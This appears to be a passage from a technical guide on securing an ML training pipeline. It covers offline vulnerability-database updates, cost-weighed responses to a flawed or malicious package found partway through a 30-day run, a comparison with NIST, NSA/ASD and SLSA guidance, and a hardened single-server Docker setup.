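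According to Trivy's *Advanced Network Scenarios*, users must update the vulnerability database on an isolated machine themselves. Alauda's *Update the Trivy Vulnerability Database in Offline Environments* describes one way to do this for Harbor, a registry with Trivy built in. A connected machine packs the database into a container image and uploads it to a private registry, and Harbor then loads it from there. Scan results can look clean because an old database lacks recent vulnerabilities, so the scan should fail if `trivy version` shows that the data is more than two days old.

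### A serious flaw on day 10 of a 30-day run

Suppose the company's next project is a 30-day training job on the same 64 GPUs, with a checkpoint saved every four hours. On day 10, the daily rescan finds a serious flaw in a package the job uses. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, each day costs $4,608, so starting over would waste about $46,000.

| Choice | GPU cost | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
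| Continue to day 30 | None | An attacker has no way to reach the flaw |
| Restart from a checkpoint on a patched image | About $200 for an hour's pause | The job uses the flawed code, but there is no sign of an attack |
| Stop at once | Up to $768 of lost work, then $4,608 per idle day | Somebody may already have exploited the flaw, or could do so before the patch is ready |

The team first confirms that the running image contains the affected version, then works out what an attacker would need to exploit the flaw. If the flaw requires a connection to a web server that the job never starts, the team can let the job continue, record its reason and patch before the next run. If the flaw is in the library that reads the conversations, the case for patching is much stronger, because customers wrote that text and the job will keep reading it for another 20 days.

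A flaw in PyTorch's code for loading checkpoints needs more care, because restarting the job runs that code. The job loaded the original weights on day one and won't load another file until it restarts, so letting it run is safer than restarting it with the old image. But a node could fail that night and force a restart, so the team needs the patched image ready right away. In the meantime, the team checks the storage logs for unexpected writes, limits write access to the job's own role and compares each checkpoint's hash with a separately stored record before loading it.

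To patch, the team changes only the affected package in the lock file, waives the cooldown for that package, and builds, scans and signs a new image. It then runs the old and new images for a few hundred steps from the same checkpoint and compares the training loss. GPU results vary slightly even between identical runs, so the team runs the old image twice to see how much difference is normal.

If the new image passes, the job saves a checkpoint and all eight nodes restart together on the new digest, because replacing them one at a time would mix two software versions in one run. The team can't change the image in an existing Kubernetes job, so it has to create a new job. The checkpoint must include the optimizer's state and the position in the dataset as well as the weights, or the run won't resume where it left off.

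Fixing PyTorch itself is harder in this example because it comes with the base image. A newer NVIDIA release may change CUDA and dozens of other packages, so it needs longer testing. The team could reasonably finish the run on the old version if the flaw affects only file loading and the checkpoint store is well protected.

### A package found to be malicious after training began

Suppose that on day 12 an advisory lists a progress-bar library in the image as malicious. The library has had access to the conversations and weights since day 1, so upgrading it isn't enough.

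The team should stop the job unless the match is wrong. The lock file can help the team check this, because attackers sometimes add a malicious file to an old, harmless release. If the advisory lists the malicious file's hash and the lock file contains a different one, the team installed another file and can probably continue.

Otherwise, the team pauses the containers instead of deleting them, since deletion destroys their memory and temporary files. It closes the remaining network routes, copies the disks and logs, and revokes every credential the job or build machine could have used. It should revoke them all at once, because an intruder with one working token may be able to steal the replacements. The team also rebuilds the build machine from scratch. The caching proxy's logs show which laptops downloaded the same file.

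The hardest decision is whether to keep 12 days of work, worth about $55,000. Every checkpoint comes from a process that contained malicious code. A restart from one of them is defensible if all of this holds:

- Independent analysts have examined the code and found only credential theft.
- The firewall and resolver logs show that it never downloaded anything more.
- The weights are in safetensors format, and a clean, isolated machine can load them.
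- A rerun of one checkpoint interval on a clean image gives a similar loss, and the model passes its usual tests.

The rerun would expose crude tampering but probably not a subtle change to the model's behaviour. If nobody fully understands the malicious code, the company should start again from the original weights. It also has to consider whether the law requires it to inform customers.

The choice is easier if the package arrived with a patch on day 10, as it might when a team waives its cooldown. Checkpoints from before the patch are then free of this code, so the run loses two days instead of 12. This is a good reason to keep the last checkpoint from every image.

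### How the steps compare with official guidance

Private companies can generally treat the official guidance as advice, unless a contract or regulator requires them to follow it. The document that comes closest to covering this pipeline is *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), which NIST, the US standards agency, numbers SP 800-218A. It lists AI training among the environments that an organisation should protect. It also states that it isn't a checklist and that its use outside government is voluntary.

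*Application Container Security Guide* (Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone, 2017) is NIST's container guide, SP 800-190. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) summarises it.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published supply-chain guidance for AI with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and six other agencies, and updated it in March 2026. The guidance lets organisations set their own priorities. The US cybersecurity agency CISA isn't among the partners, but it worked with the NSA in April 2024 on guidance for deploying AI systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). The NSA's joint guidance of May 2025 covers data security (NSA, 2025).

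SLSA is a voluntary framework that grades how well an organisation can prove where its software came from. Its Build track covers the build process, and its Dependency track, still a working draft, covers third-party packages.

| Step | SP 800-218A | SP 800-190 | Guidance from Australia, the NSA and partners | SLSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin by digest or hash | Verify acquired components | Use names that can't move | Check hashes or signatures | Pin and hash packages; base images are out of scope |
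| Scan and keep an SBOM | Watch for flaws in machine-learning libraries | Deal with vulnerable images | Keep an SBOM and scan for malware | Leaves the choice of scanner open |
| Sign | Sign models and their components | Sign images before storing them | Use signatures or provenance | Sign provenance, with the key out of reach of build steps |
| Isolate training | Consider separation; air gaps are one option for weights | Separate container traffic | Segment the network | Not covered |
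| Patch during a run | Consider the cost of rebuilding a model | Replace containers, don't alter them | Keep software patched | Not covered |

Some of this advice fits a training cluster badly. Chandramouli and colleagues suggest configuring the cluster to pull the newest version of each image. In a 30-day run, that could put different software on a replacement node. Their advice is meant for containers that a team can replace at any time, which isn't true of those in the example job. Booth and colleagues recommend allowing only indirect access to model weights. That works for people, but the code that trains the model needs direct access. They also give archiving a low priority, although daily rescans and the malware investigation both depend on old SBOMs, lock files and images.

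None of these documents covers when to stop a training run. Booth and colleagues come closest, recommending criteria for when to stop using a model and return to an earlier version. Before the run begins, a team could extend that idea by agreeing on a table like the one for day 10. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends signed drivers and verified boot for the hosts, which fills one gap in the pipeline.

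The pipeline would reach only build level 1 under SLSA, because it signs the image but not the build record. To go higher, it would need the build platform to sign that record too. It already meets one requirement for the top build level by keeping the signing key away from build steps. It follows the draft's advice to install pinned, hashed packages through one controlled path, but it doesn't produce the separate record for each package that even the draft's first level requires. The draft contradicts itself about level 3. Its summary table requires malware screening and a minimum package age, while its notes leave such policies to the organisation.

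### A reduced version for one GPU server

A small team with one server can skip the registry, the signing and Kubernetes. It still uses a base image pinned by digest, a hashed lock file and a seven-day cooldown. It builds on a laptop that has no customer data, moves the image to the server with `docker save` and `docker load`, and starts the job like this:

```bash
docker run --rm --gpus all --network none --read-only \
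    --tmpfs /tmp:exec -e HOME=/tmp --shm-size 16g \
    --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
    -v /data/chats:/data:ro -v /data/checkpoints:/out \
    sha256:<image ID> python /opt/train/run.py
```

The first line gives the job GPUs but no network access, and makes the image's files read-only. The second provides shared memory for loading data and a temporary folder where PyTorch can run compiled code. The third removes administrator rights. The fourth makes the conversations readable but not writable and provides a folder for checkpoints. The last line names the image by its ID, a hash that works without a registry. GPUs in one server can exchange data without an outside network, so a job that fits on that server runs normally.

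A scheduled pip-audit run on the laptop checks the lock file every day, and Trivy can check the image's SBOM in the same way.

The team gives up the outer boundary, though, because the server usually keeps its internet connection for updates and remote logins. Code that escapes from the container can send out everything on the disk, so keeping the NVIDIA Container Toolkit up to date matters more here than on an isolated cluster. Anyone who can run Docker commands can leave out `--network none`, and no admission rule will stop them. A malicious package on the laptop can steal whatever the laptop holds, which for a small team often includes the logins to all its other systems.
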